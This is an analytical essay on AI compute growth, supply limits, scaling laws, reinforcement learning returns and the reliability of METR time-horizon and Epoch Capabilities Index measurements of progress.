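The leading developers also have more room to grow than the industry as a whole. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. With Google DeepMind, Meta's AI lab and xAI included, the total was probably still under half. The rest runs, among other things, smaller developers' models and the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media.

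This has let OpenAI's computing power grow faster than the world's. OpenAI's roughly quadrupled in 2025 while the world's roughly tripled, so part of its growth came from getting a larger share of the chips, which it can't keep doing indefinitely.

Suppose two companies have 20% of the world's compute, and theirs quadruples each year while the world total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year, to 27% after one year, 36% after two, 47% after three, 63% after four and 84% after five. In the sixth year they would need more chips than exist. New capacity has grown more slowly since 2024, so they would reach this limit sooner. If world supply grows 2.5-fold each year, their share passes 80% in the third year, and in the fourth they would need more than the entire supply.

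From then on, the two companies can grow only as fast as total supply. For them to keep quadrupling, the world would have to more than double its AI capital expenditure every year, even allowing for better chips. Doubling alone would take that spending from $1 trillion in 2027 to $8 trillion in 2030, or around 7% of current annual world output. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

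The argument holds even if the two companies never take over the industry. Other firms hold much of the remaining compute under long contracts, and buying them out is expensive. Anthropic did this in 2026, when it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. If such deals become too expensive, the leading developers will slow down before they run out of chips to acquire.

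The same headroom would reduce the effect of level funding on the leaders. Suppose world spending levels off and the two companies raise their share of computing capacity from 20% to 60% over the next five years. Total capacity grows about ninefold, as in the table, while theirs grows about 28-fold, nearly doubling each year. The number of chips in the world would then be a poor guide to what the best-funded developers could do. The two companies would still need to spend more to get the larger share, even with world spending level.

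### What money cannot buy quickly

Some things take years to build however much a developer is willing to pay. Epoch AI has estimated how long a developer must wait at different levels of investment:

| Investment in compute | What it requires | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About half a year |
| $3 billion | Building a data center | 1–2 years |
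| $10 billion to $30 billion | Building a very large data center or a power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new leading-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the wait between spending and working computing power. Investors are unlikely to commit a trillion dollars at once when the returns are so uncertain. They prefer to pay for one step, see what it earns and then decide on the next, so longer waits slow down each round. If past trends continued, a developer would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute by about 2030, but with the longer waits the estimate is about 2035.

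So far the slowdown has not appeared at OpenAI. The lead-time estimate started from a compute stock that was growing about 2.2-fold a year, and the company has since committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 spending. Builders have also beaten the usual lead times. xAI finished the first phase of Colossus 1 in 122 days. The lead-time analysis gave a date of late 2029 or 2030 for Meta's giant Hyperion site, but Epoch AI's more recent data put it at 3.7 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028. Still, new chip factories have the longest waits in the table, and most of the industry's growth until now has come from filling and upgrading existing factories.

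**Electricity.** The United States has plenty of generating capacity in total, about 1,200 GW, but getting several gigawatts to one place is difficult. American power stations of more than 3 GW have recently taken about five years to build, according to Epoch AI, and existing stations have mostly sold their output under long contracts. Companies that decide early enough can build gas or solar plants, which take three to five years. By 2030 the power supply for a training run should cost only about 40% as much as the chips, so rich developers can probably afford these plants and are limited more by construction time than by price.

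**Packaging and memory.** Manufacturers make AI chips by joining processors and stacks of very fast memory in a step called advanced packaging. In 2024, packaging and memory were limiting the supply of AI chips. Memory's share of AI chip component costs rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in Epoch AI's estimate of May 2026. Supply can still jump when a manufacturer has prepared. Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of computing power in the third quarter of 2026, double the amount in the second quarter.

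**Consent.** Developers need permission from local governments, utilities and regulators, who may have little to gain from a data center. Amazon arranged to take up to 960 megawatts directly from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, but two utilities objected that Amazon would avoid paying its share of grid costs. Federal regulators rejected the arrangement in November 2024, and Amazon made a new deal in 2025 that sends the power through the grid. In Tucson, Arizona, the city council unanimously refused in August 2025 to annex the site of a planned data center after residents protested its water and electricity use. The developer then pursued a version of the project outside the city limits. The objectors changed both projects without stopping them. Such delays hardly matter for one site, but they could slow the whole buildout if most towns refused.

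Governments can keep companies from buying chips they have the money for. The United States restricts sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, so Chinese companies rely partly on chips from Huawei. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

### A 2024 forecast for 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI combined several of these limits to estimate how large a training run could be by 2030. It arrived at about 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP, roughly 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4. It expected electrical power to be the first limit and chip manufacturing the second. Its estimate of the limit set by training data had a very wide range, and it expected delays in passing signals between chips to matter only for still larger runs.

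The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that needed about 27 megawatts to train. A run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP uses 5,000 times as much compute. But the forecasters expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, simpler arithmetic to double the efficiency again, and training runs to last three times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, which leaves about 200 times Llama's power, or around 6 GW. A single site might supply 1 to 5 GW. A developer that spread the training over several sites could probably get more, between 2 and 45 GW.

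Construction has gone at least as fast as the forecasters expected. They thought American data centers might have about 30 GW available for AI in 2030. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, AI data centers worldwide already had a capacity comparable to New York State's peak demand by January 2026. That peak is also around 30 GW, though the two figures are not strictly comparable because the worldwide one includes other countries.

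The sites under construction are also large enough to make the forecast believable. If Hyperion has 3.7 million H100-equivalents in 2028, a developer using all of them for 300 days at 40% of their top speed could train a model with nearly 8 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP. That is more than a third of the figure forecast for 2030, and it would come from a single site two years earlier.

The largest training runs in 2025 used 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP or more. Reaching 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP in five years could require growth of up to 4.6 times a year, which is as fast as in the years before 2025 and leaves little room for a slowdown. Developers may also use more of their new chips to serve users instead of training models. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024.

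The forecast covered what was technically possible and left open whether anyone would invest the hundreds of billions of dollars required. Companies have since begun to spend on that scale, but a run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP in 2030 also depends on what they spend in 2028 and 2029. At today's growth rate, the big cloud companies would be spending well over $1 trillion a year in those years.

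## From computing power to capability

Before paying for a training run, a developer wants to know how much better the new model will be. The developer can partly predict this with scaling laws, which are fitted formulas for a model's error.

### The scaling laws

A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in existing text. Its error, called the loss, is low if the model gave a high probability to the token that came next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so a probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 10% gives a loss of 2.3. Researchers average the loss over text that the model did not see during training.

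Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured the loss of models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that set the strength of a model's internal connections. For a developer that has plenty of text and picks the best model size for its budget, they found that

L = (C<sub>c</sub> / C)<sup>0.05</sup>

L is the loss and C is the training compute. C<sub>c</sub> is a constant that depends on the text and on how researchers divide it into tokens. The exponent, 0.05, sets how fast the loss falls. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10<sup>−0.05</sup>, or 0.89, which is an 11% reduction. The pattern held while compute grew a hundred-millionfold.

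Nobody can predict text perfectly, so the curve has to flatten somewhere above zero. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula with a floor:

L = E + A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup>

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for an ideal model. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from training it on limited text. The remaining letters are constants that the researchers fitted to their results.

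Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on bigger models. Hoffmann and colleagues later concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times as much text. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests.

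The published numbers contained a mistake, because the fitting program had stopped too early. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a chart and fitted the formula again:

L = 1.82 + 482/N<sup>0.348</sup> + 2085/D<sup>0.366</sup>

Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so anyone can work out the best use of a given amount of compute and the loss that should result.

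| Training compute (FLOP) | Best model size (parameters) | Best amount of text (tokens) | Loss | Loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 23 billion | 0.4 trillion | 2.05 | 0.24 |
| 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> (about Chinchilla's) | 74 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.97 | 0.16 |
| 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 240 billion | 4.2 trillion | 1.92 | 0.10 |
| 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 780 billion | 13 trillion | 1.89 | 0.07 |
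| 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 2.5 trillion | 39 trillion | 1.86 | 0.05 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the avoidable loss. The first increase reduces total loss by about 4% and the last by just over 1%, because most of the remaining loss is unavoidable.

The bottom rows are well outside the range of the experiments, whose models had at most 16 billion parameters. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that this type of formula fits the data used to build it well but predicts less accurately the further researchers extrapolate it. There is also no accepted theory to support the extrapolation, because it is still unclear why the loss follows a power law, according to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025).

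### One curve, two readings

The same curve can make scaling look like a good investment or a terrible one. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, makes the pessimistic case in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), where he calls the scaling laws evidence of "poor but predictable scaling". By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, halving the loss takes about a million (2<sup>20</sup>) times as much compute. This is hard to see on the famous graphs because their axes are logarithmic, so a steady-looking line can represent an enormous increase in compute. GPT-3 took about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. Better methods reduce the compute needed at every point on the curve, but Ord thinks they don't change its shape.

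Predictability is worth a lot to investors. Ord thinks scaling impressed its early believers because spending could still grow so much, and because AI that could replace much of human labor would repay even enormous costs.

The factor of a million makes scaling look worse than it is, because it was calculated as if all of the loss were avoidable. In the corrected formula, loss can't fall below 1.82, so no amount of compute could halve Chinchilla's loss of 1.97. Halving the avoidable part, above that floor, takes about 49 times as much compute, less than the increase from one GPT generation to the next. Ord's main point still holds, though, because the next halving requires multiplying compute by 49 again.

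How quickly the avoidable loss halves depends on the budget. Compute for the leading training runs grew four- to fivefold a year until early 2025, and at that pace the avoidable loss halves about every two and a half years. If funding stays level and compute grows only 1.4-fold a year through better price-performance, the avoidable loss takes more than eleven years to halve. Better methods shorten both periods.

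Disputes about "diminishing returns" often confuse the claim that returns are diminishing with the claim that results are worse than the scaling laws predict. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern points out in *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’* that returns have always diminished, and that the second claim is the one that matters. GPT-4.5 did no worse than the laws predict, but OpenAI withdrew it anyway, so a model can perform as predicted and still not be worth selling.

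### What a small drop in error is worth

Customers pay for the tasks a model can complete, not for a lower loss, and the two are only loosely linked. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, looked at how often an earlier generation of models wrote working programs. Raising the compute budget from $10 million to $100 million lifted the success rate from about 65% to 75%, and on the same trend a trillion dollars would raise it to only 90%. Users had already beaten those figures by applying existing models more cleverly. CSET also noted that a small improvement may be enough to "unlock" a valuable ability.

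Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, show how that could happen. Suppose a task consists of many steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the whole task. The number of steps it can complete with a success rate of s is then

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps. A model that gets 99.9% right has the same chance of finishing one of about 690 steps. On a benchmark of single steps, their scores would differ by only 0.9 percentage points.

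The researchers then tested this with real models. They gave each one a list of words and their numbers, and had it keep a running total as words came up. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but the best open model tested fell below 50% accuracy within 15 rounds. Larger models stayed accurate for more rounds. Accuracy also fell as the task went on because models became more likely to make mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones, an effect the formula leaves out. Making models bigger did not fix this, but letting them reason before answering did. With reasoning, GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps in a single response.

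This explains why small gains are valuable, but they still take a lot of compute. A model has to halve its error rate per step to double the length of the tasks it can finish. If that rate fell only as fast as the avoidable loss, each doubling would take about 49 times as much compute. When Sinha and colleagues wrote, the length of the software tasks that models could finish was doubling about every seven months. That is far faster than bigger pretraining runs could explain under that assumption, so much of the improvement must have come from something else.

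### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Bengio and colleagues report that larger pretraining runs still help, but that gains increasingly come from what developers do afterwards.

One of these later techniques is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. This suits mathematics and programming, where checking is cheap. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of chip time to measure the returns. They found an S-shaped curve:

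R = R<sub>0</sub> + (A − R<sub>0</sub>) / (1 + (C<sub>mid</sub>/C)<sup>B</sup>)

R is the share of problems the model solves, R<sub>0</sub> is the share it solved at the start and A is the ceiling. C<sub>mid</sub> is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, the model has made 91% of the possible gain at ten times C<sub>mid</sub> and 99% at a hundred times. The researchers fitted the curve to the first half of a run of 100,000 chip-hours, and it closely predicted the second half.

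Researchers can raise the ceiling by changing the model or the training method, unlike the floor in the pretraining formula, which reflects how unpredictable language is and can't be removed by any method. Using more precise arithmetic in one part of the model raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% of problems, and using a larger model also raised it. Many popular refinements only helped the model reach the same ceiling sooner. A developer whose results have flattened may therefore need a better method more than a bigger budget.

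The other technique is to let a model reason for longer when someone uses it. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord (2025) used OpenAI's published charts to estimate how much compute each technique needs for the same gain.

| Where the extra compute goes | To go from 20% to 80% on a math competition | For a gain like one GPT generation |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | no estimate | 100× |
| Longer reasoning | 100× | 1,000× |
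| Reinforcement learning | 10,000× | 1,000,000× |

These figures are rough because OpenAI had removed the compute numbers from one of the key charts and the last column combines several estimates. If they are even roughly right, scaling up reinforcement learning looked cheap only because developers had started with so little of it. Ord thinks they had already scaled it up about a millionfold by October 2025 while at most doubling the total cost of training. Once reinforcement learning takes as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase in it multiplies the total cost by 5.5, and the next by about nine.

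Longer reasoning costs money every time someone uses the model, so a company can't spread the expense over more customers. That won't matter for some questions, because the answer only has to be paid for once. The blog post *thoughts on toby ords ai scaling series* raises the possibility that a single $100,000 query could solve an open research problem.

By February 2026, Ord expected scaling's boost to AI progress to fall by about half. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), he said he expected appreciable slowing in 2027 or later, so rapid progress in 2026 does not contradict his forecast. He also said a new kind of scaling might take over, as reinforcement learning did.

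Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more often. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two mid-sized models on 48,000 math problems and found evidence of both. On most math tests, the trained models were right more often on the first try but solved fewer problems than the originals when allowed 1,024 tries. On one puzzle, training raised one model's first-try success from 3.8% to 9.9% and its success within 1,024 tries from 34% to 51%.

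The researchers also compared how that model solved problems before and after training. After training, it used fewer strategies per question, but 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that didn't appear in the original's 16 attempts at the same question. The original might have found some of those strategies with more attempts. Training on mathematics helped with some other subjects and hurt with others, and often one of the two models improved in a subject where the other got worse, so a developer can't count on gains in mathematics to carry over to work that is harder to check.

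### The supply of training data

Almost half of the avoidable loss in the table above comes from limited text. If developers ran out of new text, they could reduce the rest of the loss by building bigger models, but the part that comes from limited text would remain however much they spent.

The largest training run that Epoch AI thought possible by 2030 would use 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP. On the corrected formula, the best use of that computing power is to train a model on about 670 trillion tokens of text, nearly 500 times as many as Chinchilla had. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* found that training datasets had been growing 2.7-fold a year. Epoch AI expected high-quality human text to become scarce, but did not expect data as a whole to run out by 2030, because developers can also use images, video and synthetic data, which AI systems produce.

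*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) found that training on the same text up to about four times works almost as well as training on new text. Further repeats add less and less, and eventually nothing. Repetition therefore stretches the supply of text perhaps fourfold, far less than several more years of growth would require.

Synthetic data could stretch the supply of training data much further in some subjects. A model can write thousands of solutions to a math problem, a program can discard the wrong ones, and the developer can train the next model on the rest. This in effect turns compute into data, and Epoch AI thinks compute for this kind of training could keep growing even if the human contribution grows much more slowly. But in a subject such as history or management, no program can reliably pick out the good answers, so a model trained on another model's output may learn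 the first model's mistakes.

### The case that present methods will stall

Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. But several leading researchers expect, for quite different reasons, that today's methods will fall short of human-level intelligence.

Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, thinks AI companies have already given up on scaling alone. In an interview covered by Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026), he said that since late 2023 they have been wrapping their models in conventional code, while telling investors a simpler story about size. He calls these systems neurosymbolic because they combine a neural network with explicit rules. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the more than 500,000 lines of code that surround the model in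 Claude Code, its programming assistant. Marcus's *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* also cites an experiment in which a hybrid system solved a stacking puzzle 95% of the time, compared with 34% for the best purely neural robot model.

The code around the model clearly matters, but its length is little evidence of how much of the improvement it explains. Infobae's columnist, who builds such systems for companies, recalls that until 2025 a model left alone for ten steps would stray from its task, so his team wrote rules for every case. GPT-5 also did its 2,100 additions in a single response, which surrounding code can hardly explain. If Marcus is right about where the gains come from, though, level funding would slow progress less than the scaling laws suggest, because writing such code mostly takes engineers rather than huge amounts of compute.

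Marcus's second argument is about reliability. Anthropic's Mythos model reached a time horizon of about sixteen hours in 2026, but Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that this means succeeding only half the time, and only on software tasks. He predicted that Mythos would complete less than 20% of the jobs in the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of paid online work. By November his case had become largely economic. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) argues that models may improve too slowly to justify the trillions going into them, and admits that high valuations lasted much longer than he expected. This is a weaker claim than saying that technical progress will stall, and it could be true even if every scaling law holds.

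Yann LeCun, who left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist in late 2025, objects to building intelligence out of language. Text is more orderly than what a camera or a robot's sensors record, and he thinks a system has to learn how the physical world behaves before it can plan well. His company, AMI Labs, has raised $1.03 billion to build systems that learn this way, called "world models". In March 2026 The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* quoted him as saying that language models were getting really good at code but would not lead to human-level intelligence "at all". By June he had softened a little, saying that better language models might be one path but "kind of a slow way", according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026).

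The results of 2026 don't settle LeCun's argument, because the most striking ones are in mathematics and programming, where he already expected language models to do well. A fairer test would be whether robots that rely on today's methods learn to handle unfamiliar places. His own approach is also unproven, and he has said its applications will not arrive next year.

Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks the problem is where today's models get their knowledge. He said in a July 2026 speech that developers had used up many of the best sources of human data and that AI would have to learn from its own experience instead (金, 2026, *强化学习之父：静态数据模式已达天花板，下一代AI路线靠经验*). In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and Javed, his former student, call synthetic data "a big mistake" because the world is far more complex than any simulation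 of it.

Sutton's most testable claim is about discovery, which he thinks requires producing variations, evaluating them and keeping the good ones. An ordinary language model produces variations but can't evaluate them. In The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he grants that systems with a way to check their work, including Claude Code, are capable of true discovery.

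In 2025 Epoch AI still cited proving a substantial new theorem without human help as a task on which scaling had brought little improvement. In 2026 AI systems proved many new theorems, including some that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades. That fits Sutton's account, since a program or a mathematician can check a proof. It also counts against the expectation that systems built on language models would only repeat what people already know. It is still unclear how far such systems can go where nobody can check the answer quickly.

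Sutton's other complaint is that models stop learning when training ends. Teaching a model something new later tends to overwrite what it already knew, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that the problem would be solved in a satisfying way in 2026, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. Sutton also thinks it can be solved, but he expects the solution to come from different algorithms. Oak Lab, which he co-founded in July 2026, wants to build an agent that learns continuously on 20 watts of power, about as much as a human brain uses. If that worked, how much a developer could spend on compute would matter much less.

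## How fast capabilities are advancing, and how far the measures can be trusted

If today's methods were about to stall, measurements of progress should eventually show it. People on both sides of the argument about whether they will stall mostly cite the time horizon, a measure from the nonprofit evaluator METR, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

### How METR computes a time horizon

METR first measures how long each of its tasks takes a skilled person. It pays programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks are self-contained and a program can check the results. The people doing them know nothing about the project beforehand, so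 a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire two hours.

An AI model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. The formula in a March analysis by METR (2026) simplifies to

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>β</sup>)

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task, and t is the time the task takes a person. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. METR fits h and β separately for each model. The 80% time horizon is h × (1/4)<sup>1/β</sup>.

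METR first estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two estimates imply a β of about 0.59, which means the model should complete about 96% of one-minute tasks and a third of sixteen-hour tasks.

A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a model may do much better or worse on a particular one. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish them several times faster.

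### From seven months to 3.6

In March 2025, METR estimated that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, it expanded its task collection from 170 to 228 and recalculated its estimate (METR, 2026). By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

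| Published | Basis | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Models since 2019 | about 7 months | 3.3× |
| January 2026 | Models since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6× |
| January 2026 | Models since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9× |
| January 2026 | Models since 2024 | 89 days | 17× |
| November 2026 | Longer and harder tasks | about 3.6 months | 10× |

Part of the drop in doubling time from seven months to 3.6 comes from looking at more recent models, and part from changing the tasks. The old tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days for models since 2023, and the new ones gave 131 days for a largely overlapping set of models. With the new tasks, METR's estimates fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5, which made the line between them steeper.

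Still, a simple check suggests that growth has sped up. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour when Anthropic released it in February 2025. If horizons had doubled every seven months after that, the best models would have reached about eight hours by November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues found that public models reached up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, which would require a doubling about every four and a half months.

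Any one model's time horizon is much less certain than the trend. METR estimated Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to more than twenty. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the horizons of the leading models in 2025 were rising through the range from one to four hours, where METR had just 14 tasks. METR's larger set of tasks helped, but models soon became too capable for that set too, and METR warned in May 2026 that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with those tasks.

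The estimates also depend on choices in the analysis. METR estimated a 50% time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but the estimate falls to 9 hours if METR counts the model's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as successes. A few odd failures on easy tasks flatten the whole fitted curve, so a model that did better on those tasks would get a lower 50% horizon.

### A common scale for many tests

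The ECI combines scores from many benchmarks, using a method that examiners developed to compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a similar index of mathematics questions:

p = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−a(θ − b)</sup>)

Here p is the chance that a model answers a question correctly, θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A computer estimates all of these together from the full set of results. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if enough other models link their tests. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

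Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards. Ramez Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon in METR's sample. By that conversion, a gain of 8 points a year means the horizon doubles every seven and a half months, and a gain of 15 means it doubles every four months. Both are close to METR's figures for the same periods, but the agreement is less impressive because both measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics.

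### Did progress accelerate?

A curve with a bend can fit noisy data by chance, so Epoch AI tested whether such a curve would have helped predict the performance of later models. It fitted eight types of curve to each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, the mathematics index and an index built from WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems. One type was a straight line, which would mean steady progress. Another was a pair of lines, one for models that reason before answering and one for the rest. The other six allowed a single change of pace or various kinds of continuous acceleration, including a curve that rises to infinity at a fixed date.

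The researchers fitted each curve to the early data only, scored its predictions for the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the process. For the ECI, the time horizon and mathematics, a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others, predicted best. Reasoning models started with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. For WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not concentrated on that kind of work. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would have been hard to detect.

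This is good evidence that progress in mathematics and programming has accelerated, but weak evidence about what comes next. Several of the continuously accelerating curves predicted nearly as well as the pair of lines, and extending them gives very different forecasts. If the pair of lines is right, the speed-up came from a change of technique, and whether it continues depends on how much further developers can push reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which Ord expects to become very expensive.

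OpenAI's figures for pretraining loss, published in November 2026, are consistent with a change of technique. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on this measure, although they are almost three years apart. Nearly all of the improvement between them must have come from later stages of training and from reasoning. Pretraining loss has been falling again since GPT-5.3, so the latest gains have more than one source. AI-assisted research is probably another source of gains at Anthropic, judging by METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

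### Outside software

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a version of the method to other work, including self-driving and using a computer by looking at the screen. The data were often thinner, but horizons in other fields also grew exponentially, from very different starting points. Horizons in mathematics were close to those in software. Horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because models had trouble making out what was on the screen. A factor of 40 to 100 is five to seven doublings, so if horizons in both fields double every four months, computer use is about two years behind software. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in a real kitchen.

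Judgment is harder to test because no program can score it. For its November report, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment and colleagues did find models improving on tasks that are hard to score, so there is no sign yet that this lag is permanent. But choosing a research direction takes this kind of judgment, so a forecast for AI research that relies only on coding results will probably be too optimistic.

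### The human timings

Nathan Witkin thinks METR's graph is beyond repair. In Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, he objects that METR timed only about three people per task and recruited them from its own professional network. It also paid them by the hour, so most earned more by working slowly, although the fastest person on each task got a bonus. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, testers spent a quarter to three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. On tasks from METR's own code, its engineers were 5 to 18 times as fast as the outside testers.

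METR did not comment on the article, but it has conceded much of this elsewhere. In a March analysis, it estimated that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of three of the true length, and that 80% of the estimates for tasks nobody managed to time are within a factor of four. Correcting for this noise might shorten the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

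Its defense is that the trend matters more than any single horizon. In a list of limitations that METR (2026) published in January, one of the method's main authors argues that even errors that grow with task length would hardly change the doubling time, because the longest tasks are roughly 10,000 times as long as the shortest. Witkin replies that the errors may indeed grow with task length. An expert can't do a ten-second task much faster than anyone else but might do a ten-hour task in one hour, in which case AI has improved more slowly than the graph implies.

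A ten-thousandfold rise in the time horizon is about 13 doublings. If METR has overstated the length of its longest tasks tenfold relative to its shortest, the true rise is a thousandfold, or about 10 doublings, and the doubling time is a little over nine months instead of seven. Long-run growth would still be very fast even with an error that large.

The recent acceleration is less certain. METR's estimate rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 nine months later, doubling every 3.7 months. If the lengths of five-hour tasks are overstated by just a factor of two relative to one-hour tasks, the doubling time is 6.4 months and most of the acceleration disappears. One of METR's own researchers has raised this possibility, and METR had human timings for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The ECI and the mathematics index are better evidence for the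 acceleration, because they also show it and neither uses human timings.

Witkin also suspects that models had seen some of the tasks during training. About 15% of the tasks are public, and removing them changes most models' 50% horizons by no more than a tenth, but lowers the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to just over 7. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the estimate falls because the model is very good at the optimization problems among them.

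### Reliability

Marcus objects that succeeding half the time is a low bar, and his objection applies to any job where mistakes have serious consequences. He also says that nobody has data for success rates of 95% or 99%. He compares people who extend the graph indefinitely to someone who sees a baby double its weight in four months and expects a trillion-pound adult.

METR agrees that some work needs a success rate of 98% or more before it is worth automating. It says it cannot measure a 99% horizon, because that would require about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths and almost no marking errors. If 2% of the tasks were broken, every model would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero. METR expects horizons at high reliability to grow about as fast as those at lower reliability, since the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates.

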